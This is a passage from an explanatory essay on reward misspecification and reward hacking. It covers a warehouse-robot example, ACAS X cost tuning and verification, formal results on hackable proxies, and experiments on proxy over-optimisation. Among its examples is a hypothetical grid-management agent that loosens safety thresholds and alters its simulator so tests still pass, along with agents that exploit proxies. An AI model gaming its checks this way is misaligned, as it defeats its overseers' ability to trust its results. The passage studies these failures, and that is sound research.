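In layout B, the shortcut through the zone still takes 4 steps, but the long way now takes 20. Under the old reward, the long way returns 20 − 20 = 0 and the shortcut returns 20 − 4 − 10 = 6. In layout A, the long way returned 8 and the shortcut 6, so the route with the higher return has changed from the long way to the shortcut.

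Suppose the designer retrains the robot in layout B, the algorithm finds the best policy, and the real warehouse matches the simulator exactly. The optimisation and deployment links then hold, but the robot still walks through the people. The training log shows no fault, because 6 is the highest return available in this layout. The reward was no closer to the true objective in layout A. It led to the right route there because the long way took fewer than 14 steps, the length at which both routes earn the same return.

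The short cut violates G ¬zone ∧ F delivered in both layouts, since the formula contains no points or step counts. Without that formula or an equivalent plain sentence, the designer and the inspector lack several things they would normally rely on.

### A criterion for calling the reward wrong

Most people would call the reward in layout B wrong, but that judgment needs a definition of a wrong reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan, in *Expectation Alignment*, point out that researchers had built methods for handling misspecified rewards without defining what a misspecified reward is. Their definition starts from the user's expectations, each of which constrains how often the agent visits some set of states. In the warehouse, the user expects the robot to spend no time in the zone and some time at the delivery bay. A reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the robot's real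 environment breaks at least one expectation. By this definition, the reward is misspecified in layout B but not in layout A.

Without the list of expectations, nobody can apply the definition. An inspector who objects to the 6-point route is then adding a new expectation, and the designer can reply that the robot did what it was rewarded for.

A reward can be tested in a similar way against a formula. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that turns formal requirements into rewards. It calls a method of doing so valid if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the requirement. The tool includes several published methods, and the paper can state that one of them may produce inferior policies while the others come with a guarantee. This comparison is possible because the requirement exists separately from the rewards.

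### A test oracle

In software testing, a "test oracle" is a rule for deciding whether an observed result is correct. Suppose the robot has made 10,000 test runs and the log records its position at every step. A short program can use the formula to mark as failed every run with a step in the zone. To check "eventually delivered", the tester also has to set a deadline, say 40 steps.

A tester who has only the reward would naturally fail runs with a low return. In layout B, this rule passes every run that goes through the zone and fails a run that takes the long way, which has a return of 0. The return is a sound oracle for detecting a policy that training has left short of the optimum, but it gives the wrong result for the fault that matters here, which is going through the zone.

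People can also serve as oracles. Anyone who watched a video of the short cut would object, and this works well for a few dozen runs. But watching 10,000 videos is impractical, and two viewers may disagree about whether a robot that passes half a metre behind someone is too close. Someone who decides after seeing the results can also adjust the standard to fit them. Writing the rule down beforehand prevents this, but it doesn't determine how many runs are enough.

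### A check by someone else

A second engineer who receives the reward and the trained robot can repeat the training and confirm the returns. This checks the optimisation, but it relies on the same reward, including any mistakes in it. An outsider with a requirement can check the robot against that requirement without using the reward.

Hahn and colleagues show how this works on a small problem. A gambler with 5 units makes fair bets, hoping to reach 7, and quits if the total falls to 1 more than once. Their tool learns a betting strategy from rewards, then passes the resulting behaviour to a model checker, which computes the probability that the gambler meets the written objective. The learned strategy succeeds with probability 5/7, the best achievable. The model checker works only on finite models written out in full, which most robots lack. Even without such a model, the inspector could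 use a program to scan a log of test runs for zone entries, and so check the robot without trusting the designer's numbers.

### A reason to expect the reward to carry over

A designer may state the expectations correctly but write the reward for an environment that differs from the real one. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases no reward satisfies the expectations in both environments. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. Rewards in their model attach to a state and an action, and the agent cannot act after it reaches an end state, so only the presses can be rewarded. Any reward that leads the agent to the safe state must therefore favor the switch that the supervisor believes is dangerous. The supervisor would reject that reward as wrong, even though the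 expectation "end up in the safe state" needs no change.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but not that they are common. A reward for arriving in the safe state would avoid the problem in this case. The warehouse reward fails differently, because its penalty already applies to the zone itself, which is what people care about, but the robot still crosses the zone once the detour is long enough.

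The formula applies to any layout in which somebody has labelled the zone correctly. If the zone blocks every route to the bay, no policy can satisfy the formula. A check would find this, and a manager would then have to decide whether to move the shelves or clear people from the zone. With the reward alone, the robot would cross the zone without anyone having made that decision.

### A record that others can audit

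Two years later, a new engineer reads the numbers 20, −1 and −10 in the code. The −10 may have been an estimate of harm, the designer may have picked it because the robot stopped exploring when the penalty was larger, or it may be left over from an earlier floor plan. Any penalty greater than 16 would have kept the robot out of the zone in layout B, but without a written requirement the engineer has no reason to calculate this.

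Aviation has met this problem with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes tuned parameters and heuristic rules in the TCAS logic whose justification has been lost. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes.

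### ACAS X: the costs

The US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research in 2009 on ACAS X, a successor to the collision avoidance system TCAS II. ACAS X uses a large table that gives a score to each possible piece of advice in each situation. To produce the table, the designers wrote down a Markov decision process, with probabilities for how aircraft and pilots behave, and a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. They then computed the scores by dynamic programming, without the trial-and-error learning used in reinforcement learning.

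*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a computation that starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and assigns a high cost to the states in which they collide. It then steps back one moment. For each state and each piece of advice, it adds the cost of giving that advice to the average cost of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the advice with the lowest total. Repeating this step fills the table. In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

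The cost function acts as a surrogate reward. It assigns a high cost to near collisions, a low cost to alerts, and further costs to reversing or strengthening an instruction. Holland and colleagues describe how experts tuned these costs through nine versions in fifteen months. After each version, the team simulated the system on encounter models and recorded encounters, compared it with TCAS, and adjusted the costs. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more disruptive instructions to climb or descend, so the team added a cost that grew with the size of the change the pilot had to make.

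By the last version, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.48% of what it would be with no system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. The team designed the reward by careful trial and error, and could judge the results because aviation defines a near mid-air collision exactly, as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Because the designers knew the model and solved it, the optimisation link was about as strong as possible, apart from errors from rounding positions and speeds to a grid. The remaining faults were likely to lie in the costs or the model of flight.

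### ACAS X: the proof

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) made the absence of near mid-air collisions a formal requirement and built their own model of flight, which contains no costs. For each instruction, they worked out a safe region. If the other aircraft is in that region, no near mid-air collision can happen as long as the pilot follows the instruction in any way the rules permit.

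Suppose an aircraft in level flight meets another head-on at the same height, and its pilot immediately obeys the instruction "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The model assumes an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, so the aircraft reaches the required rate in about 3.1 seconds, after gaining 39 feet, and has gained 100 feet after about 5.5 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 800 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by about 4,400 feet in that time. They must therefore be at least 4,900 feet apart when the climb begins to be still 500 feet apart horizontally when their heights differ by 100 feet. A pilot who climbs faster than required only gains more height. Jeannin and colleagues proved the general version, for all speeds and distances, with the theorem prover KeYmaera.

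A computer can evaluate the resulting formula for any entry in the table, and the team evaluated it for all 648,591,384,375. Assuming that pilots respond after 3 seconds, 97.7% of the entries were "safe or unresolvable". This figure includes situations in which no available advice would have met the proved conditions, so it is not a safety rate. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion entries, the table gave advice outside the safe region although better advice existed.

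Many of these entries are harmless in practice. The system updates its advice every second and often waits before disturbing a pilot. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore proved a more lenient condition that accepts advice as long as a later instruction can correct it. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how sharply pilots were assumed to react. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so even the remaining entries need not lead to a near collision.

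In some of the counterexamples, the advice was plainly bad. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. Another aircraft, 600 feet higher and 4,000 feet away horizontally, is descending at 25 feet per second. The horizontal gap closes at 200 feet per second, so they pass each other in 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, the first climbs 660 feet while the second descends 500, and they pass 560 feet apart. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the first aircraft levels off about 68 feet above its starting height, and unless a later instruction corrects this, the other passes about 32 feet away.

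The 2015 paper attributes a similar case mainly to inaccurate estimates of the time until the aircraft meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system as a result. They had independently found the 560-foot case through simulation rather than proof. Both methods depended on an exact definition of failure.

### Advice that was optimal and still wrong

The do-not-climb faults came largely from the model, but other faults came from the cost function. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) rebuilt an earlier version of the system from the designers' publications and checked it against properties they wrote themselves in a probabilistic logic. One property covered cases where the system gives no advice although a near collision is likely. When both aircraft fly level, less than 100 feet apart in height, the rebuilt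 system gives no advice during roughly the last 12 seconds.

They call this "an artifact of the costs". Presumably an alert still incurs a cost when it is unlikely to help, so the lowest-cost action is to give no alert, though a pilot might take the silence to mean the way is clear. The situation has at most a 0.3% chance of arising from any starting state they considered. But the silence is optimal under the cost function, so a check against that function would not have flagged it.

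Another property concerned alerts that stop and start again. The designers had penalized switching directly from "climb" to "descend", but in one scenario the system advised a climb for two seconds, gave no alert for one second and then advised a descent. The pilot received contradictory instructions within a few seconds without a direct reversal.

### What the proof assumes about the sky

The proofs also depend on a model of flight, so they strengthen the deployment link only as far as that model is accurate. Jeannin and colleagues assume that both aircraft fly a straight horizontal course, that the intruding aircraft keeps a constant rate of climb or descent, and that the system knows every position and speed exactly. They also checked the table only at its stored entries. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between entries, and the interpolated advice can differ from the advice at every surrounding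 entry. The 2016 paper therefore calls the comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes the assumption about the other aircraft by treating the encounter as a game in which that aircraft may climb, descend or turn within fixed limits. It proves that from suitable starting positions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, even if the other aircraft moves in the worst way those limits allow. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

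Pilots are the hardest part of a collision avoidance system to model. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that earlier work optimised the advice for a pilot who responds to every alert in the same way, and that safety can suffer when real pilots don't. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's analysis, the highest probability of a near collision from any starting state was about 7 in 10,000, but it fell to about 2 in 100 million when they assumed that the pilot always reacts at once.

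## What theory says about optimising a proxy

Without a written R*, nobody can evaluate the 2ε/(1−γ) bound. Theorists instead assume that some unknown true reward exists and prove what follows when an agent optimises a different one. They are trying to make Goodhart's law precise. The law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. It does not specify when a measure fails, how badly, or after how much optimisation.

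### Rewards that never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Take two reward functions with expected returns J₁ and J₂, an environment and a set of policies. The pair of rewards is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable, meaning that a change of policy that raises the return on one reward can leave the return on the other unchanged but can never lower it. A trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return, is unhackable with any other reward. Two equivalent rewards, which rank all the policies identically, are also unhackable. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

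In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. To raise its proxy return, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. Skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true return never falls and the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the other two rooms (1 against 0) but a lower true return (1 against 2).

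The first pair is unhackable only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, one possible policy is to clean only the attic, on half of all days, which has an expected return of 0.5 on both rewards. Another is to clean only the kitchen, every day, which gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on a set of policies must be equivalent on it if the set contains an open set. Roughly, this condition means that the set includes some policy together with every slight change to that policy's action probabilities. The set of all policies meets this condition, so over all policies no useful proxy can be simpler than the true reward and never conflict with it.

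This is because a policy's expected return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. If F(s, a) is the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s, its return is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. Each policy is therefore a point on a map whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward is a plane tilted over that map. If two planes tilt in different directions, moving in some direction on the map raises one return and lowers the other. A short step that way gives the pair of policies that makes the rewards hackable. If both planes tilt the same way, no such direction exists, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

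Limiting attention to good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best return also contains an open set. In the warehouse, a robot that takes the short cut on one run in ten returns 7.8, while a robot that never enters the zone but wastes a step on three runs in ten returns 7.7. Both are close to the best possible return of 8, and the reward ranks the first robot, which sometimes walks among the workers, higher. The same theorem covers policies that act almost deterministically.

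For any reward and almost any finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the original and not equivalent to it. The proof gradually tilts the original reward's plane until two policies are about to swap order. At that point they tie, and the new reward ranks the policies as the original did except for such ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a non-trivial reward can only increase in one direction or the other along that line, so any two such rewards rank the policies in either the same order or exactly the reverse order.

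The positive result is of little use to a designer because the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. The room for simplification can also be small. In an environment with two states and two actions, and so four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that for each possible ranking a proxy could treat only one pair of policies as equally good before it became trivial. Learning algorithms also usually pass through randomised policies, if only to explore, so the finite set of deterministic policies is seldom the relevant one.

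The negative result is weak for a different reason. The definition counts every reversal, however small, in both directions. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no training run on dishes will find that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

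A similar theorem applies to the deployment link. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that two models of how an environment behaves, such as a simulator and the real warehouse, rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless one model is trivial or they are equivalent. The size of these reversals can be bounded. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two models' probabilities for the next state differ by at most δ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences). Then the models can't rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps in return larger than roughly δ/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, that bound is 0.1 out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 10 out of 100, so a simulator that is accurate enough for short tasks may be too crude for long ones.

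### A proxy that leaves something out

Hackability doesn't measure how much harm a proxy does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) examines how much harm an incomplete proxy can do. Its model describes the world as a list of attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible, and C also rises with each attribute, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. The robot's proxy rises with each attribute it includes but omits at least one. Starting from today's state, the robot increases the proxy until it reaches or approaches its highest possible value.

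Take two attributes for the warehouse, speed x and care around people y, both measured from today's level. They compete for the same working time, so x + y ≤ 0. Let the utility be

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y)

so that each further gain in an attribute matters less and each further loss matters more. Today U = −2. If the proxy is speed alone, the robot takes time from care. At x = 1 and y = −1 the utility is about −3.1, at x = 3 it is about −20, and at x = 10 it is about −22,000. Had the warehouse started out slow and overcautious, at x = −1 and y = 1, the same proxy would have helped at first, raising U from −3.1 to −2 before doing harm.

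Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. One is that, for any utility level, the states that are possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, any sufficiently extreme state is either impossible or bad. This condition is also necessary. For example, if U = x + y, so that one unit of speed always made up for one unit of care, the robot could trade one for the other forever and U would stay at 0.

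The other condition for an "arbitrarily bad" outcome is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If a physical barrier kept care from dropping below −1, the damage in the example would stop at −3.1. The result also depends on the optimiser not stopping early, because the theorem is about where the process ends.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total utility rose at first but ended below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

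They also describe two solutions. The first is for the robot to hold every attribute the proxy doesn't mention at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. The warehouse robot could then use only slack in the schedule. But the designer would need a way to hold constant things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy as the state changes. Under further assumptions about U and C, this increases utility even if the robot behaves as unhelpfully as the current proxy permits. The ACAS X team revised its costs in a similar way, though only in simulation, before anyone flew with the system.

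### The right attributes at the wrong rates

The philosopher Neth objected to the theorem in 2026, arguing that real proxies may include every attribute and merely simplify how they combine. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this objection and analyses proxies that rise with all the attributes people care about but trade them off at different rates.

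An optimiser of such a proxy ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible states are bounded, optimising some proxy of this kind drives human value down to a given level or lower if and only if the frontier contains a point that people value that little. In their example, a restaurant's AI agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The frontier includes a point where it serves the most meals possible and satisfies nobody, and some proxy that rises with both attributes has its maximum there. The warehouse reward has this form because it penalises both zone entries and late parcels, and its fault is the rate at which it trades one against the other.

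Checking a proxy on a sample of cases may miss a serious fault. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. A proxy that gets the first three right but gives the crash a value of 1 agrees with people on 75% of cases, yet optimising it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could agree on all but one and still have its maximum at a crash. They prove that such a proxy exists in continuous worlds however strict the test, since it can match human values everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst state, where it spikes.

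They point out that such a spike is unnatural, and their theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more likely error, in which the proxy gives a small reward for being in a state that is only useful for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 but each visit takes 100 steps, so pursuing it yields about 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 per step for waiting in the useful state, its best policy is to wait there and never go to the goal.

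How often optimising a proxy goes wrong depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Suppose the true value of outcomes follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals the true value for 999 outcomes in 1,000, and for the remaining one it adds an error of between 100 and 1,000. The top 1% of outcomes by proxy score have an average true value of about 2.4, because most of them are good. The top 0.1% have an average true value of about 0, no better than outcomes picked at random, because nearly all of them score highly only because of the added error.

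The error in a proxy has a heavy tail when extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three cases. Goodhart's law is benign when the true value has the heavier tail, so that optimising the proxy remains useful. It is weak when the link between the proxy and the true value fades to nothing under strong selection, and strong when further optimisation does harm. Earlier analyses assumed that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that this doesn't change the kind of effect when both tails are light. They also give an example in which over-optimisation occurs with a heavy-tailed error and a light-tailed true value. A designer can't use these results to predict which case a project is in, because the tail of the error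 consists of rare outcomes that nobody has examined.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a designer has to communicate. The true reward attaches a number between −1 and 1 to each outcome, where an outcome can be as detailed as a full record of everything that happens. The proxy comes from information the designer conveys about this reward. An agent that knows exactly how the environment works then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They measure the information conveyed as the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, in bits. If the designer's messages all have the same length, each must be at least that many bits long.

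Their theorem says that if the agent's average true reward is to reach a safety threshold T, then

information ≥ (1/α) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

The expression in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The uninformed level, q, is the average true reward when a capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to people's preferences, plus half the standard deviation. If nearly all outcomes are worthless to people, q is close to 0. The KL factor measures the information needed to do better than q. Roughly, if one outcome in 1,000 is good, naming a good one for certain takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and doing so half the time takes about 4 bits.

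The attainability α is the highest average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome it aims for, where the average is over the environments the designer thinks possible. Dividing by α accounts for the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be reachable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. To be safe, the proxy must therefore give a good outcome the highest score in most of the groups, and each of these groups adds to the KL divergence required. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan with a long list of alternatives.

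Take a threshold of 0.5, an uninformed level of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million. The KL factor is

0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits

and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A single photograph can take up more space than that, so with these values the theorem is no obstacle. Other values give very different results:

| Uninformed level q | Attainability α | KL factor | Minimum information |
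|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4.0 bits | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 13.9 bits | 1.7 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a trillion | 4.0 bits | 0.5 terabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a billion billion | 4.0 bits | 500,000 terabytes |

Making good outcomes a million times rarer raises the bound only three- or fourfold, because q enters through a logarithm. Attainability enters directly, so the bound becomes prohibitive mainly when each outcome is extremely hard to bring about on purpose. Marklund and colleagues think this is the realistic case. For an AI agent that maintains software, an outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes and that a plan might need millions or billions of them. But the KL factor measures the information needed to single out some safe outcome, which equals the information needed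 to describe one outcome in full only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

The bound also relies on an assumption that real preferences plainly violate. Theorem 1 in their paper treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. A warehouse manager who says "nobody gets hurt" rules out an enormous number of possible days at once, but under independence the manager would have to rule them out one by one.

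Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which assumes that outcomes fall into known cells and that all outcomes in a cell have the same reward. The bound keeps its form, but α is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the cell. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be either all reachable or all unreachable. If so, a cell is as hard to reach as any of its members.

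The whole argument depends on that claim. Suppose a cell contains a million records of a good day in the warehouse, which differ only in details such as the minute at which each parcel arrives. If each record is independently reachable with probability one in a million, the chance that at least one is reachable is about 63%. With q = 0.001, the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6. If the records are either all reachable or all unreachable, the bound stays at 4 million bits. The independent case seems the better approximation for details that nobody cares about, since a capable robot that can't deliver a parcel at one exact minute can usually deliver it at another. The argument is stronger when all good outcomes share the same difficulty, such as when the only route to the bay runs through the zone.

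They also assume that what people value is independent of what is attainable. This assumption is doubtful, because people have long arranged the world to make good outcomes attainable.

Still, the theorem captures a real difficulty with fixing objectives one fault at a time. In the paper's example, a software agent manages an energy grid, and its reward penalises outages and checks that the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer who had thought of this could have forbidden it in one line, but the agent searches far more strategies than a designer can list.

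### Stopping early

The same paper contains a positive result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that maximises the proxy but is penalised for moving away from a starting distribution over policies. The starting policies are the best anyone could choose without information about the environment or the reward. A number λ sets the optimisation pressure. When λ is 0, the agent keeps to the starting distribution, and as λ grows, the proxy matters more.

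They prove that, however few bits about the true reward the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a better average result than the best uninformed policy. The only substantive condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them.

The proof uses a proxy that is a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. Suppose two policies look equally good beforehand, but one is worth 1 and the other 0, so picking at random is worth 0.5 on average. If the proxy is a tenth of the true reward plus noise that averages 0, slight optimisation pressure shifts the odds a little towards whichever policy scores higher on the proxy. That is sometimes the worse policy, but on average the shift favours the better one, and at λ = 0.4 the expected value is about 0.51. With only two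 policies, more pressure would do no harm. It does harm when there are so many policies that the top score almost always belongs to one with a large error.

The gain may be this small, and the theorem gives no way to find a good λ without knowing the true reward. Developers limit optimisation by keeping a policy close to an existing one or by ending training early, and choose the stopping point by experiment. In several settings, experiments on over-optimisation do find that the true reward rises and then falls.

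### Worse than optimal, worse than nothing

These results measure failure in different ways, and the choice of measure matters when deciding whether to deploy. Much of the theory uses regret, the gap between a policy's value and that of the best possible policy. Suppose two warehouses are each worth 100 a day without a robot. In the first, a perfect robot would raise this to 130, but the actual robot lowers it to 80. In the second, a perfect robot would raise it to 200, and the actual robot raises it to 150. The regret is 50 in both, though the first robot does damage and the second is a success. The 2ε/(1−γ) bound also measures loss from the optimum, so it cannot distinguish these cases either.

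*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026), by the same three researchers as the information bound, proposes another measure, based on two reference values. The first, the baseline, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and the world carries on without it. Any result below the baseline is harmful. But a robot that knocks over a vase is harmful without being catastrophic, so the definition needs a second value to set a scale.

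The worst possible return would be a poor choice for that second point, because only a malicious agent would aim for it. The usual worry is about an agent that pursues something else and causes a disaster on the way, as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest. The second reference is therefore the orthogonal value, the expected return of a course of events that has no statistical connection with what people want. To fix one such course among many, the definition takes the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program describes. With V for the agent's expected return, performance is η-catastrophic if

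V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

for a degree η between 0 and 1. If the warehouse is worth 100 a day without the robot and 0 in the orthogonal case, a robot that reduces it to 97 is 0.03-catastrophic, and one that reduces it to 20 is 0.8-catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values exactly for a small grid. The world starts near a desirable square because of earlier human effort, and people keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the good starting point and 3.7 from the later improvement, and the orthogonal value is 0.

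Their fuller illustration is Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A world of a billion cells with 440 kinds of block has 440 to the power of a billion possible states. A very short program can pick one at random, and a random state almost certainly contains no city, park or building. Replacing a city that somebody spent years building with such a state would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, although the random state is far better than a city designed to horrify its owner.

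This definition assesses the trained policy, which hackability does not, since a pair of rewards can be hackable even when the trained policy is harmless or excellent. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed another definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy's best policy does worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy. This allows a comparison with current practice, but a single reference point can't distinguish a small loss from a ruinous one.

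The new definition also reveals a weakness in the March theorem, which defines the uninformed level as the value that a highly capable agent would achieve with an unrelated reward. The November paper calls this kind of definition "problematic" because its validity depends on non-obvious facts about what such an agent would do. The inequality still holds, but calling a return near q a "catastrophe" requires a separate argument about the environment in question.

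The designer still has to say what people value. Someone has to estimate the baseline, which is the true return of a warehouse without the robot, and the orthogonal value is an average over what the designer might turn out to want. For a decision to deploy, the baseline is easier to estimate, since people can at least observe how the warehouse runs today.

### Perfect optimisers and trained agents

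Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot approaches the highest proxy value that its world permits, and the agent in the information bound knows its environment perfectly and makes no mistakes. No trained system meets these assumptions. Learning algorithms often settle on a policy well short of the best, and an agent that has seen only a small part of its environment can't exploit the rest. Skalse and colleagues don't assume a perfect optimiser. They ask only whether some improvement on the proxy could reduce performance on the true objective, so their theorem doesn't show whether training will find such an improvement.

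The results showing harm also assume a fixed proxy, but designers do change rewards. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if it keeps learning what people want than if its objective is fixed in advance. They also note that developers commonly stop training early and then freeze the parameters of deployed systems, after which the systems no longer explicitly optimise anything. Some researchers worry that such a system may still behave as though it were pursuing an objective, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

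Imperfect optimisation protects people only where the harmful policy is hard to find. In layout B, that policy is to take the shorter route to the bay, and even an ordinary learning algorithm will find it.

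## Measured gaps between proxy and objective

Experiments are needed to determine how often training finds a harmful policy. Researchers usually write both a proxy reward and the true reward, which the warehouse designer doesn't have. They train the agent on the proxy alone, then score the finished policy on the true reward to measure the gap.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies included every term in the true reward but weighted the terms wrongly. Others measured a different quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time, or covered only part of the road network. They also varied how capable the agent was, mainly by making its neural network 100 to 10,000 times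 larger.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and all have 3 km to go. If it merges and all the cars drive at 25 metres per second, each journey takes two minutes. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 30 metres per second, and the average speed rises to about 28.6. But even if the stopped car sets off after an hour, the average journey takes more than four minutes.

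The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies. For four of these the fall was sudden: at some network size the policy changed its behaviour, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. Anyone watching only the proxy would have seen a sudden improvement. Giving the agent finer control over a car's acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Longer training on a Riverraid proxy raised the true reward at first and then reduced it.

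In most cases the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated across runs, but the true reward still fell. Like the railway junction example, these experiments show that broad agreement on a sample proves little.

The count of five harmful proxies depends on which rewards the experimenters declared to be true. In the insulin simulator, the proxy measures the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the "true" reward is the expected cost of treatment for a patient who struggles to pay. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which raised the total cost, calculated at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Many doctors would prefer the proxy. The other four proxies did no harm as networks grew.

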